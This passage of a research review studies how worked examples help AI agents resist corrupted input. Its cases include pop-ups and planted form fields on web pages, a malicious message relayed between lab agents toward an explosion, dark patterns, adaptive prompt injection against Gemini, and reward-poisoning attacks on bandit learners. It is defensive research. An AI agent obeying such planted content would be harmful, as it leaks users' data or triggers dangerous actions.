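The pop-ups did not measurably lower the agent's performance, so the examples had no loss to reverse. The original test has 72 tasks, and the percentages correspond to 29 completed on clean pages and 30 under attack without the examples, and 33 and 29 with them. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance, so the −6.9 in the last column is not evidence that the examples did harm.

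The pop-ups did so little damage to task success because, in the test Zhang and colleagues built, the software discards any click on a pop-up, so the agent loses only a step. In their own runs, pop-ups lowered GPT-4o's task success from 63.9% to 45.8%, but they allowed 30 steps per task, while Yang and colleagues allowed ten. A plausible explanation is that the ten-step limit had already ruled out the longer tasks, which a distracted agent is most likely to leave unfinished. The two studies also used different versions of GPT-4o. Under the ten-step limit, Gemini and Claude each lost three tasks to pop-ups and completed four more with the examples, but these differences are too small to draw conclusions from.

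The examples thus stopped the agent from clicking on pop-ups but did not make it better at its tasks. Stopping the clicks is still useful, because on a real website a click might open a malicious page or install software. A task success rate measured where clicks are harmless does not reflect that risk.

Planted fields lowered success by about 40 points, and the few-shot examples recovered between roughly half and six sevenths of that loss. These gains are too large to be due to chance. They also don't reflect a general improvement, because success on clean pages fell slightly. However, "success" means something different on attacked pages.

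The form-filling agent works in two rounds. It first describes the next action based on a screenshot, such as typing a first name into the form. It then receives a list of the page's elements in code and picks the one that matches, or answers that none does. On an attacked page, the list contains two first-name fields, and nothing in it links either one to the box on the screen. Yang and colleagues argue that the agent has no way to identify the real field and should refuse both, so they count declining to act as a success.

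Counting a refusal as a success is a reasonable standard for protecting the user's data, much like crediting the delivery agent for asking the driver when a report breaks off. But the success rates don't separate steps in which the agent filled in the real field from steps in which it declined, so the recovery shares measure a return to acceptable behaviour and are weak evidence of how many forms were completed. An agent that declines keeps the user's name private but leaves the form empty, while one that fills in the planted field leaks the name and may then complete the task.

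The scoring also affects the comparison between examples and instructions. It isn't obvious that the agent should stop when two fields match, and the defensive examples presumably showed this rule. An instruction that stated the rule might have narrowed the gap. On clean pages, success fell by only 2.9 points, so the examples did not make the agent refuse much more often there.

### An invented memory for groups of agents

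An example can also take the form of a false memory. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven language-model agents that send each other messages. After work began, one agent received a malicious message meant to cause an explosion. Any agent that believed the message could reword the request and pass it on, until it reached the agent controlling the laboratory's robot.

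The researchers call their defence a vaccine. At the start of every agent's history, they inserted an invented episode in which the agent had received a malicious message and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent only refused, and in the active one it also warned the other agents. The episodes had nothing to do with explosions, and one involved a request to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. The vaccine is therefore a single worked example of handling the same kind of attack with different content.

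For comparison, other agents received written safety instructions, again in a passive version (beware of suspicious messages) and an active one (also work against their spread). A separate test measured cooperation as the share of odd but harmless requests an agent agreed to carry out. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion (%) | Harmless requests accepted (%) |
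|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive instructions | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active instructions | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

The active vaccine cut the share of explosions from 23.3% to 10.0%. Its lead over the written instructions is within the margin of error, but the two defences differed greatly in their effect on ordinary requests. According to the paper's summary, defences tend to reduce cooperation. On these figures the instructions did so, but neither vaccine measurably reduced it on average. The contrast was starkest in one version of GPT-4o. With active instructions, it prevented every explosion but accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. With the active vaccine, it prevented 94.4% of explosions and accepted 92.2% of harmless requests.

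Written instructions failed in opposite ways in the two studies. Web agents told to ignore pop-ups kept clicking on them, and laboratory agents told to beware of suspicious messages rejected harmless ones. Both instructions left the model to decide what counted as suspicious. An example shows the model how to classify at least one input, and the models seem to have generalised sensibly from it.

The results varied between models. GPT-4o mini allowed an explosion in half of its simulations both with the passive vaccine and with no defence, but the active vaccine raised its success rate to 86.1%. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the active vaccine than with no defence. Each figure is based on 36 simulations, so a difference of five or ten percentage points means little. The cooperation test is also narrow, because it measures whether a model agrees to one odd request, not whether it can complete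 a research project. Peigné and colleagues used only twelve malicious messages, all fairly simple and none written to get past the vaccine.

### Newer agents and attackers who adapt

Yang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence either, and all their models date from 2024. Later work suggests that examples still help newer agents, but less. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) studied dark patterns, deceptive designs that steer visitors towards something they did not want, such as insurance already ticked at the checkout or a false claim that an item is about to sell out. Four agents, built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, completed nearly 100% of 600 tasks on clean pages and an average of 23.4% on pages with a dark pattern.

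Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the prompt, with an instruction to avoid them, raised average success to 42.6%, a recovery share of about 0.25. Using a second model to inspect each page and point out the suspicious element raised it to 58.3%, a recovery share of 0.46. The prompt helped most against false urgency and false popularity, which are easy to see, and less against misleading wording. In many of the remaining failures, the agent mentioned the trick in its written reasoning but went along with it anyway.

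Several differences could explain why the gain is so much smaller than Yang and colleagues found. Cuvin and colleagues describe their examples as information about dark patterns, not as solved steps with a risk analysis and a correct action. They also count a deception as successful if it works at any point in a task, which is a stricter test than counting steps. Avoiding a dark pattern also often takes extra work, such as finding and removing an item the site has added to the basket, whereas an agent can avoid a pop-up by ignoring it.

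Another result from Cuvin and colleagues is relevant to the risk analysis. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, dark patterns succeeded in 71.2% of tasks, up from 37.6%, although the agent also completed more of its tasks. In one case, the agent was shopping for the best air fryer and saw a pop-up urging it to buy a particular model. It closed the pop-up whether its reasoning limit was short or long. With the short limit, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later chose another product. With the long limit, it later treated the sales message as a hint that the product might be good, and bought it. Content that the agent has decided to ignore stays in its record and can still influence later steps.

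More specific advice may help. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) compared a general caution, a warning with examples, and a warning that described the exact trick on the page and how to avoid it. The warning about the exact trick worked best, but agents still fell for the trick 43.0% of the time. The comparison covered only two scenarios per agent, and developers rarely know which trick a page will contain.

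Attackers who adapt to the defence are harder to stop. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 a description and examples of instructions hidden in the content its tools retrieve. Attackers who tuned their text against the defended model succeeded more often than those who did not, and their most effective method succeeded in almost every trial.

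The same researchers also varied the number and position of the examples, using the older Gemini 1.5 Flash and no adaptive attackers, and found that position mattered more. Four pairs of examples at the start of the prompt did no better than one pair, and both left attack success around 90%. A single example placed after the untrusted email reduced attack success to about 20%, but the model then wrote noticeably worse summaries of harmless emails.

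Some older attacks no longer work on newer models. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model without a defence and found that none of a selection of established hidden-instruction attacks worked, while 17.5% of newly generated ones did. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) likewise concludes that hidden instructions remain an unsolved problem when the attacker can adapt. A developer who copied the 2024 pop-ups into a prompt today might therefore be showing the agent attacks it already resists. The developer would need to choose examples from attacks that still succeed against the model in use, and replace them as attackers changed their methods.

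## Robots and vehicles with altered views of the world

A robot can receive corrupted input without any adversary, because a camera may slip, fail or show only part of the scene. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can control a robot arm directly from camera images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, separately tested how the model uses examples and how it copes with altered views. The model never had an example in its prompt while its view was altered, so the results don't show whether examples protect a robot against corrupted input. They do show what examples did on ordinary input and how much the model could do without them.

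### The control loop

The main tests used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls or folding clothes. Each episode begins with an instruction and a description of the task and its scoring. The following steps then repeat:

1. The model receives three colour images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, and the current position, angle and opening of each gripper.
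2. It names a target for one or both grippers, with positions in metres. It can also give up.
3. Conventional software, with no learned component, plans a path to the target and moves the arm. If the target is out of reach, the software returns an error and the model tries again.
4. The next observation contains new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target.

The model gets no depth measurements or object positions, so it has to estimate coordinates from flat images. It keeps all earlier text but only the images from the last two observations. An episode lasts at most 100 model calls, and ends sooner if it reaches the simulator's limit on movement.

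Without examples, Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 episodes, ahead of all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 0.9% with the same software. Astra's success rate was 31% on open-ended tasks that depend on understanding an instruction and 4% on tasks that need precise movement.

### One example from a different layout

Zhang and colleagues tested examples on 34 of the tasks, each with ten layouts (arrangements of the objects). The model attempted each of the 340 task-layout pairs once per condition. The example always showed a successful run of the same task in a different layout. In one condition it consisted of camera images with the gripper positions recorded at each image, and in the other it described the same run in prose.

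Success fell from 22.9% with no example to 17.9% with the image example and 12.9% with the text example. Every condition used the same 340 pairs, so the falls can be tested by counting the pairs whose outcome changed. The image example turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures, a net loss of 17, or about 1.9 standard errors. The text example turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, a net loss of 34, or about 4.1 standard errors. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the harm from the text example, but it could explain the harm from the image example.

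The examples also did little to help Astra solve new tasks. On the 15 tasks it had never solved in the matched runs, Astra succeeded in 2 of 150 episodes with the image example and in none with the text example. On the other 19, success fell from 41.1% to 31.1% with the image example and 23.2% with the text example. The image example raised success on 7 of the 34 tasks and lowered it on 12, while the text example raised it on only one.

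Part of the reason may be that the prompt already contained most of what an example usually supplies. The tool definitions set out the format and the task description explained the goal, so an example could add little beyond showing how to move. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one choice of example and one way of inserting it, and they avoid concluding that few-shot prompting fails on robots in general.

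### Precision or copied geometry

Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Astra may usually interpret the task correctly without an example but fail because it can't move precisely enough, which an example doesn't fix. Or it may copy positions or angles from the example that are wrong for the current layout. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, or rule out simpler causes such as the longer prompt.

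The precision explanation is incomplete because it explains why an example would make no difference, but not why success would fall by ten points. The model could have done worse because it copied the example's geometry, but then the example with exact gripper positions should arguably have done more harm than the prose example. Perhaps the images offset some of the harm by showing the model that the objects were elsewhere.

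A direct test would record where the gripper goes when it misses. If the model copies the example's geometry, the misses should shift towards the object's position in the example, and they should grow as the two layouts differ more. If precision is the only problem, the misses should look the same with and without an example. Another test would remove the coordinates from the example but keep the order of the steps and the way of gripping each object. Using an example from the current layout would not distinguish the two explanations, because it would give the model the coordinates it struggles to estimate and so should help in either case.

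Later experiments with Astra had very different results, though none was designed to separate the two explanations. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on RoboDojo with improved control software. *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed the model each example as a series of small movements with the images before and after. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used one of Astra's own successful runs as the example. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined video frames, written steps and recorded movements. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested one annotated example on two tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for Zhou and colleagues and for EBench, and scores out of 100 with partial credit for the others.

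| Test | No example | With example | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, images | 38.0 | 39.9 | 111 |
| Wang and colleagues, text | 38.0 | 35.2 | 111 |
| Liu and colleagues, ten tasks | 45.6 | 60.6 | about 50 |
| Sharma and colleagues, five tasks | 53.5 | 73.0 | 50 |
| Zhou and colleagues, five tasks | 64 | 86 | 50 |
| EBench, placing a picture frame | 5 | 65 | 20 |
| EBench, installing a gear | 15 | 15 | 20 |

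The gear task fits the precision explanation well. Without the example, the robot lifted the gear but left it outside the assembly area. With the example, it brought the gear to the right place between two others and lowered it, but still earned no credit in 15 of 20 episodes. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that the example made little difference to success rates on their two tasks with precise placement. Wang and colleagues improved performance much more through better control than through examples. Stopping each movement after at most 0.8 seconds, so that the model could observe the scene again, raised the score on precision tasks from 9.4 to 25.0. Adding depth images cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 episodes.

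There is also some evidence that models copy the demonstrated motion. Liu and colleagues gave a real robot three examples of folding a towel. It scored 100 on the towel from the examples and 90 on an unfamiliar one, but only 40 on a larger towel. They suggest that the model followed the demonstration too closely. The figures are rough because each towel had only five trials, but a fold of the wrong size is what copying would produce. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple*, point out that a demonstration shows a path, a set of objects, their relations and a goal at once, without indicating which of these the robot should reproduce.

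The way an example expresses movement may matter too. Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues used movements relative to the arm's current position, and both found large gains from examples. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues, who had the model name absolute positions, found a clear benefit. A relative instruction such as "move down four centimetres and close the gripper" is more likely to suit a new layout than a fixed point in space. But the studies differ in many other ways. One pilot test also fits this explanation less well. *VICTR* (2026) gave Astra ten examples and relative movements, and reports that the examples helped it less than they helped a model trained for robots.

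Even the large gains are uneven across tasks. In the ten-task test by Liu and colleagues, one example raised the score for building a tower from 16 to 100 but lowered the score for sorting objects from 100 to 71. Each score comes from five layouts. On 50 layouts, the robot with an example scored 80.6 for building a tower and 85.5 for sorting objects, so the five-layout scores exaggerate both effects. The example also took up space that the model had used for a record of its own actions, so the comparison changed two things at once.

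The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to combining examples with altered views. They used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies the lighting, camera angle, sensor noise, object layout and other features of a scene. The examples came from the same tasks under different changes. Success was 64% with no example, 46% with only the first and last frames of a run, 64% with a sequence of frames, 78% with written steps and 86% with everything combined. The last gain is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't run the examples on unaltered scenes, so the four-cell test is missing two cells. The examples may simply have taught the robot the tasks. In one case, written steps led it to a suitable grip on a bowl inside a drawer, which would be just as useful in an unaltered scene.

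### Altered views without an example

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered what the robot saw or how it moved, without giving the model an example or explaining what had changed. The robot had to lift a named object from among several, and they chose eight layouts that Astra had already solved.

| Alteration | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| All images flipped top to bottom | 8 |
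| All images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Right wrist camera only | 3 |
| Every movement shifted at random, by 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Coordinate axes reversed | 4 |

The perfect score in the first row is a result of how the layouts were selected. Astra solved this task in 42 of 50 episodes in the full evaluation, and a fresh run on the chosen eight might not have been perfect, so a score of 6 out of 8 is little evidence of harm. Losing two cameras or having every movement shifted probably did lower success, but a score of 3 out of 8 has a 95% interval of about 9% to 76%, so these scores don't reliably rank the alterations.

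Only the four changes to the cameras are corrupted inputs in the strict sense, because the correct action stays the same. Random shifts alter the movement after the model has chosen it, and reversed axes change which numbers are correct. Both are still useful tests, because the model can discover the problem only by observing the effects of its commands.

In one episode with reversed axes, the robot had to pick up scissors. After its fourth command, the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table, and the model wrote that its forward/back estimate "was reversed". The software rejected the next target as out of reach, but after several more corrections the robot lifted the scissors on the nineteenth call. The tool description may have given the model a hint by listing the permitted heights as negative numbers. In an episode with random shifts, the model read that the gripper had missed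 its target by 129 millimetres, and it later succeeded.

### Correction from feedback

Correcting an action after seeing its result is different from learning from examples, even though the model's weights stay fixed in both cases. Examples show what worked in other episodes, while feedback shows what the last action did in the current one. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction between using a demonstration to infer the intended behaviour and using the outcomes of actions to infer how a system responds. A single movement could reveal that the axes were now reversed, but demonstrations recorded with normal axes could not.

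The notes in these episodes are good evidence that Astra reacted to what it saw, but they don't show how much of its success depended on that. Some episodes may have succeeded because the alteration did little damage, or because the robot had several attempts. Zhang and colleagues didn't remove the model's earlier actions from the record to test whether it needed them.

Feedback helped to a limited extent in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues. Astra completed 34% of subtasks on the first try, 43% within two tries and 50% after five or more. After a near miss in a precise movement, its next try succeeded about a third of the time. Retries hardly helped with errors in understanding the scene in any of the models, although such errors were rare. The models also treated 24% to 39% of the subtasks they attempted as finished when they weren't, and so didn't retry them.

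Feedback also helps only if the agent can act again. The delivery agent chooses one action and stops, so it can't learn from sending a parcel to the wrong place unless the firm records the outcome for next time. It can ask the driver for a new observation, but otherwise it has only what was already in the prompt. Much the same is true of a robot that drops a glass.

A model's earlier attempts can become context for later ones, a method between feedback and examples. After Astra failed a task in all five trials, Sharma and colleagues had it write instructions for itself based on the failures. It then succeeded in three of five new trials, and in all five after one revision. In *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026), Astra completed 2 of 36 trials without a memory, 19 with one, and 23 with lessons it had drawn from its own experience. Such lessons can include the model's own typical mistakes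 and what corrected them, which a recording of an expert cannot.

Examples can also teach correction directly. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes robots that had low success rates at folding a cloth and closing a lid, even after five human demonstrations. The researchers added short recordings of a person noticing a misalignment and adjusting. These resemble matched examples because they pair an error with the right response.

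### Driving in bad weather and dense traffic

Khurram, Moeini and colleagues (2025) took the idea of learning from earlier attempts further in *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL*. In simulated driving, they gave a language model a record of its own past decisions and their scores, a method they called in-context reinforcement learning.

The model made one decision per second of simulated time. It could accelerate, slow down, carry on, or change lane to the left or right. It received camera images and a text that described the road, the car's own position and speed, nearby vehicles and the weather. Its record can be written as

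(S₀, A₀, R₁), (S₁, A₁, R₂), …,

where S is a situation, A the action the model chose and R the reward that followed. The instructions asked it to choose actions that would increase the total reward.

Unlike a single example, which shows an action somebody has judged to be right, this record can include bad actions, marked by a low reward. It comes from the model's own drive, grows as the drive continues, and lets the model compare actions, for instance by showing that braking late scored worse than changing lane early. But the scores have to be reasonably accurate, and here the model scored its own decisions. In one printed case, it accelerated on a slightly wet, empty road and gave this decision a score of 0.76. The simulator's measurements were used to evaluate the finished drives.

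Khurram and colleagues tested two manoeuvres, a highway junction and a left turn at an intersection, each in four kinds of weather and three traffic densities. They compared the record with a plain prompt, chain-of-thought prompting, Best-of-N and Self-Refine. In Best-of-N, the model proposes three decisions, scores them and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its decision until it settles on one. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of weather and traffic, on scales from 0 to 1. Safety measures how well the car avoids coming close to a collision, and efficiency compares its speed with the speed limit or the surrounding traffic.

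| Method | Junction, safety | Junction, efficiency | Intersection, safety | Intersection, efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Chain of thought | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Best-of-N | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Self-Refine | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Record with scores | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The record of past rewards gave the best balance of safety and speed, though the ride at the junction was slightly rougher than with the plain prompt. Some of the gain may come from asking the model to judge its decisions. Best-of-N also does this, and it was nearly as safe at the junction without the record, though much slower.

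The gains also appeared in clear weather. At the junction, the plain prompt averaged 0.37 for safety in clear weather and 0.63 in the worst weather, and the record raised both to 1.00. At the intersection, the record raised safety by about 0.10 in clear weather and 0.13 in the worst. Khurram and colleagues conclude that the advantage becomes more evident as the weather worsens, but they base this on how often their method ranked first or second, not on how much the record improved the score.

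Traffic made a much greater difference at the junction. With the plain prompt, safety fell from 0.99 in normal traffic to 0.21 with three times as many cars. The record raised safety in the dense traffic to 0.97, a recovery share of about 0.97. At the intersection, however, the record raised safety more in normal traffic (0.81 to 1.00) than in dense traffic (0.77 to 0.83). The tables give no margins of error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

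Neither the weather nor the dense traffic corrupted the text that was the model's main input. The text named the weather and gave the car's exact position and speed, even in fog that would have spoiled the camera images. Dense traffic changes which action is right, but the text still described the nearby cars accurately. The study is therefore good evidence that a scored record can help a model adapt to harder driving, but weak evidence that it helps with unreliable sensors. Khurram and colleagues also didn't vary the length of the record, and they list how much context is needed as an open question.

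### When false observations raised success

Corruption can even improve an agent's score. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and some positions block other parts from moving. The agent has to work out these hidden connections and move one particular part within 20 steps.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 controlled a real robot arm, with ten trials for each type of observation. It solved the puzzle in 80% of trials whether it was given ordinary colour images, images with depth, or an exact written list of positions. It reached that level sooner with colour images (by step 11) than with the list (by step 15), even though it misread the result of its action about 22% of the time with images and 5% with the list.

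Zenkri and Brock suspected that the errors were useful, and tested this in a simulation with GPT-4o. After each action, the program inverted the reported outcome with a set probability, so a part that had moved might appear not to have moved. The puzzle did not change, and the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials when the reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at roughly two thirds, about 2.85 times as high, when 40% of the reports were false, and fell at higher error rates. Each error rate had only 30 trials, and picking the highest of several results tends to exaggerate the peak, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

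The likely reason is that the false reports broke up repetition. With accurate reports, the agent repeated a sequence of three or more actions in about 80% of trials. If a blocked part doesn't move, the agent sees the same situation and tends to try the same thing again. A false report changes what it sees, which can prompt a different action. Repetition was about 26% less common at the 40% rate, and the agent succeeded more often in settings with less repetition. This is a correlation, so something else could have contributed, but it fits the earlier finding that an agent's record of failed actions can lead to more failures.

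More success therefore doesn't mean that the agent was reasoning better about the lockbox. Suppose a part is equally likely to move or not. An accurate report then provides one bit of information, while a report that is false with probability 0.4 provides

1 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.03 bits.

An agent can hardly get better at working out the hidden connections from reports that contain almost no information, but it can find the solution by chance more often if it stops repeating the same moves. This trial and error would be a fault on a machine where a wrong move causes damage.

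This also complicates the recovery share, which assumes that corruption lowers success. In the lockbox, a defence that helped the agent ignore false reports might bring the repetition back and so appear harmful. An example might also raise success only because it made the agent try something new. Counting repeated actions would help to reveal this, as would comparing the agent with one that chooses parts at random. Zenkri and Brock compared o1 with a simple strategy modelled on how people solve such puzzles. When given the exact positions, this strategy opened the lockbox every time and needed fewer steps than o1 did with any kind of observation, so accurate information did not hinder a solver that used it well.

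## Learners that choose actions from falsified reward histories

If the rewards in a record like the driving model's are false, the model infers what to do from corrupted evidence, and accurate information about the current situation doesn't fix that.

Researchers often study this with the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. Suppose that when the gate is locked, the delivery agent must learn whether to leave parcels with a neighbour or retry the next day. After each parcel it learns whether the customer was satisfied, but not how the other action would have turned out. It has to try both often enough to compare them, then mostly use the better one. The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm.

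*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) presents the bandit problem as a prompt containing a description of the arms, the earlier choices with their rewards, and a request for the next choice. The history of choices and rewards works much like a set of examples. Its rewards are evidence about which action to prefer, so a false reward can be evidence for the wrong one.

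### How many examples outweigh the false ones

The simplest case has two actions and n examples, each pointing to one of them. Suppose each example independently points to the wrong action with probability q, which is below one half, and the learner follows the majority. It can go wrong only if at least half the examples are wrong, so the share of wrong examples must exceed its expected value, q, by at least 1/2 − q. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value, then gives

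P(error) ≤ exp(−2n(1/2 − q)²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln 20 / (2(1/2 − q)²) ≈ 1.5 / (1/2 − q)².

The bound is conservative, so the table also gives the smallest odd number of examples for which the error, calculated from the binomial distribution, is below 5%.

| Chance that an example is wrong | Examples needed according to the bound | Examples needed by direct calculation |
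|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.30 | 38 | 17 |
| 0.40 | 150 | about 67 |
| 0.45 | 600 | about 270 |

If each example is falsified with probability q, halving the distance between q and one half quadruples the number of examples needed for the majority to be reliably correct. When q is one half, the examples carry no information, so no number of them is enough. When q is above one half, adding examples makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

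The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every example is equally relevant, and that the learner counts them all equally. Real errors often come in batches. If a clerk misreads one code and mislabels forty parcels, the forty wrong labels are closer to one independent error than to forty. The learner can sometimes tolerate more errors when there are more than two actions, because the errors may be spread over several wrong actions, so that the right one leads with less than half the votes.

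Language models may not follow the majority of their examples, since one wrong example in eight misled the small models. In some settings, though, they do respond to the weight of evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models given enough coin flips in the prompt revised their estimates roughly as probability theory requires, and that most deviations came from poor starting beliefs. In a bandit problem, the names of the arms can supply such beliefs. According to *Semantic Bandits* (2026), informative names made models explore less, which improved results when the names matched the rewards and severely worsened them when they didn't. The table's figures therefore apply to a learner that counts votes, and a language model may need more or fewer examples.

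### Recommenders trained on simulated choices

In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples and the share that were false. Their learner was LinUCB, a conventional recommendation algorithm that estimates how much each feature adds to an option's appeal and adds a bonus for options it has little data on. A language model supplied the examples by predicting, from descriptions of people, which of two options, such as two COVID-19 vaccines, each person would choose. LinUCB trained on these predictions and then continued learning from the choices of real survey respondents.

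GPT-4o generated the simulated choices, and the researchers reversed a share of them before the training. The table gives the percentage reduction in regret compared with a recommender that had no head start. A negative number means the head start increased regret.

| Choices reversed | 1,000 simulated choices | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
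| 40% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −5.0 | −7.8 |
| 60% | −4.8 | −10.9 | −21.5 |
| 70% | −7.9 | −19.5 | −32.4 |

Bayley and colleagues conclude that the head start is useful up to 30% reversal, loses its advantage at around 40% and does harm beyond 50%. Their figures differ slightly from this conclusion. At 40% they still show a gain of 2% to 3%, with margins of error that exclude zero, and at 50% they already show harm.

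This fits the derivation in that the effect changes sign between 40% and 50%, and more data magnifies it in both directions. But the derivation implies that examples at 50% are useless rather than harmful. They did harm here because the recommender treated 10,000 random simulated choices as real evidence, and it took many real choices to outweigh them. A recommender that gave simulated choices less weight would probably have lost less.

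The simulated choices also contained errors before anyone reversed them. If a share e is wrong to begin with and the experimenter reverses a random share p, the distance from one half becomes

1/2 − q = (1 − 2p)(1/2 − e).

When e and p are both 0.3, the distance is 0.08, and the bound on the number of examples rises from 38 to about 235. In the paper's own analysis, reversal shrinks the preferences the recommender learns by the same factor, 1 − 2p.

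Replacing choices at random is milder than reversing them, because half of the replacements match the original choice. Replacing 70% of choices is therefore equivalent to reversing 35%, which is below the point where the advantage disappeared. In the vaccine experiment, even with 70% replaced, the recommender did about as well as one with no head start, or slightly better.

The thresholds do not carry over reliably to other data. Bayley and colleagues tested four language models on three surveys, about vaccines, immigration applicants and holiday destinations. With 10,000 simulated choices and 30% of them reversed, the head start lowered average regret in only 4 of the 12 combinations. On the immigration survey, with the same share reversed, all four models gave a gain of about half a percent with 1,000 choices and a loss of 2% to 4% with 10,000. Most of these differences are within the margins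 of error, but the four models agree in direction, so more data can do harm even when most of the examples are unreversed.

A likely reason is that the models disagreed with people systematically, which breaks the assumption of independent errors. Qwen 3's choices of holiday destination raised regret by 1.4% to 2.5% even when none were reversed. Within each survey, the language model whose preferences were closest to real people's produced the largest gain. However, measuring that closeness requires a sample of real choices, which a new recommender may not have.

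### Training a learner to expect false rewards

An adversary can do more harm than random reversal by choosing which rewards to change and how. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a model to cope with this. They started from the decision-pretrained transformer, which Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. It works as follows:

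1. A program generates many bandit problems with known best arms. Each has five arms, with average rewards drawn between 0 and 1, and single rewards vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.3.
2. The model reads a history of actions and rewards from one problem and learns to predict the best arm.
3. In a new problem, the history starts empty. The model picks an arm according to its predicted probabilities, adds the result to the history, and repeats. Its weights no longer change.

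Lee and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to posterior sampling, in which the learner chooses each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the evidence so far.

Sasnauskas and colleagues added a stage of adversarial training in which 200 problems ran at once, each with its own attacker. At a random 10%, 20% or 40% of steps, the attacker could change the reward the model saw by an amount fixed for each arm. A penalty discouraged it from exceeding a budget for the size of its changes. The attackers learned to lower the model's true reward, while the model learned to predict the truly best arm from the falsified history. The researchers then tested the model against attackers from separate training runs.

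The table gives regret over 500 choices in new problems, where lower is better. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. Every method faced attackers trained against the adversarially trained model. Thompson sampling is a hand-written form of posterior sampling, and UCB picks the arm with the highest plausible average. Trimmed UCB discards extreme rewards before averaging the rest.

| Method | No false rewards | 10% false | 20% false | 40% false |
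|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model | 11.8 to 13.8 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 22.8 |
| Original model | 12.1 | 22.2 | 34.6 | 61.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 27.8 | 51.6 | 106.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 28.8 | 51.6 | 101.3 |
| Trimmed UCB | 9.2 to 15.8 | 18.9 | 34.6 | 88.4 |

The first row covers three models, one trained for each level of poisoning. Measured against the original model, adversarial training has a recovery share of 0.76 to 0.80 at all three levels, and it adds at most two points of regret when rewards are not falsified. Nearly all of its benefit therefore appears only when rewards are corrupted. A version of Thompson sampling designed to resist false rewards did hardly better than the ordinary one. The ranking was also the same whichever method the attackers had trained against. At 40% poisoning, the adversarially trained model had regret of 24 to 30 in every case.

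This recovery is possible because most rewards are uncorrupted. Suppose an attacker subtracts 1.3 from the best arm's reward in 40% of steps. The arm's average falls by 0.52, enough to make a very good arm look mediocre. But the uncorrupted rewards still cluster around the true average, well apart from the false ones, and a model that has seen many such histories can learn which cluster to rely on. Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that the argument holds only if the true averages can still be identified from the corrupted data.

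The model also seems to have learned patterns in how the attackers falsify rewards. Its regret at 40% was 39.7 when the false rewards came from random shifts, compared with 22.8 against trained attackers. The reverse was true of Thompson sampling, which had regret of 34.1 under random shifts and 106.3 against trained attackers. An attacker that always lowers the best arm's rewards may reveal which arm is best, whereas random shifts do not. Training against random shifts gave weaker protection than training against the attackers, with regret of about 40 rather than 24 when the attackers were aimed at the original model.

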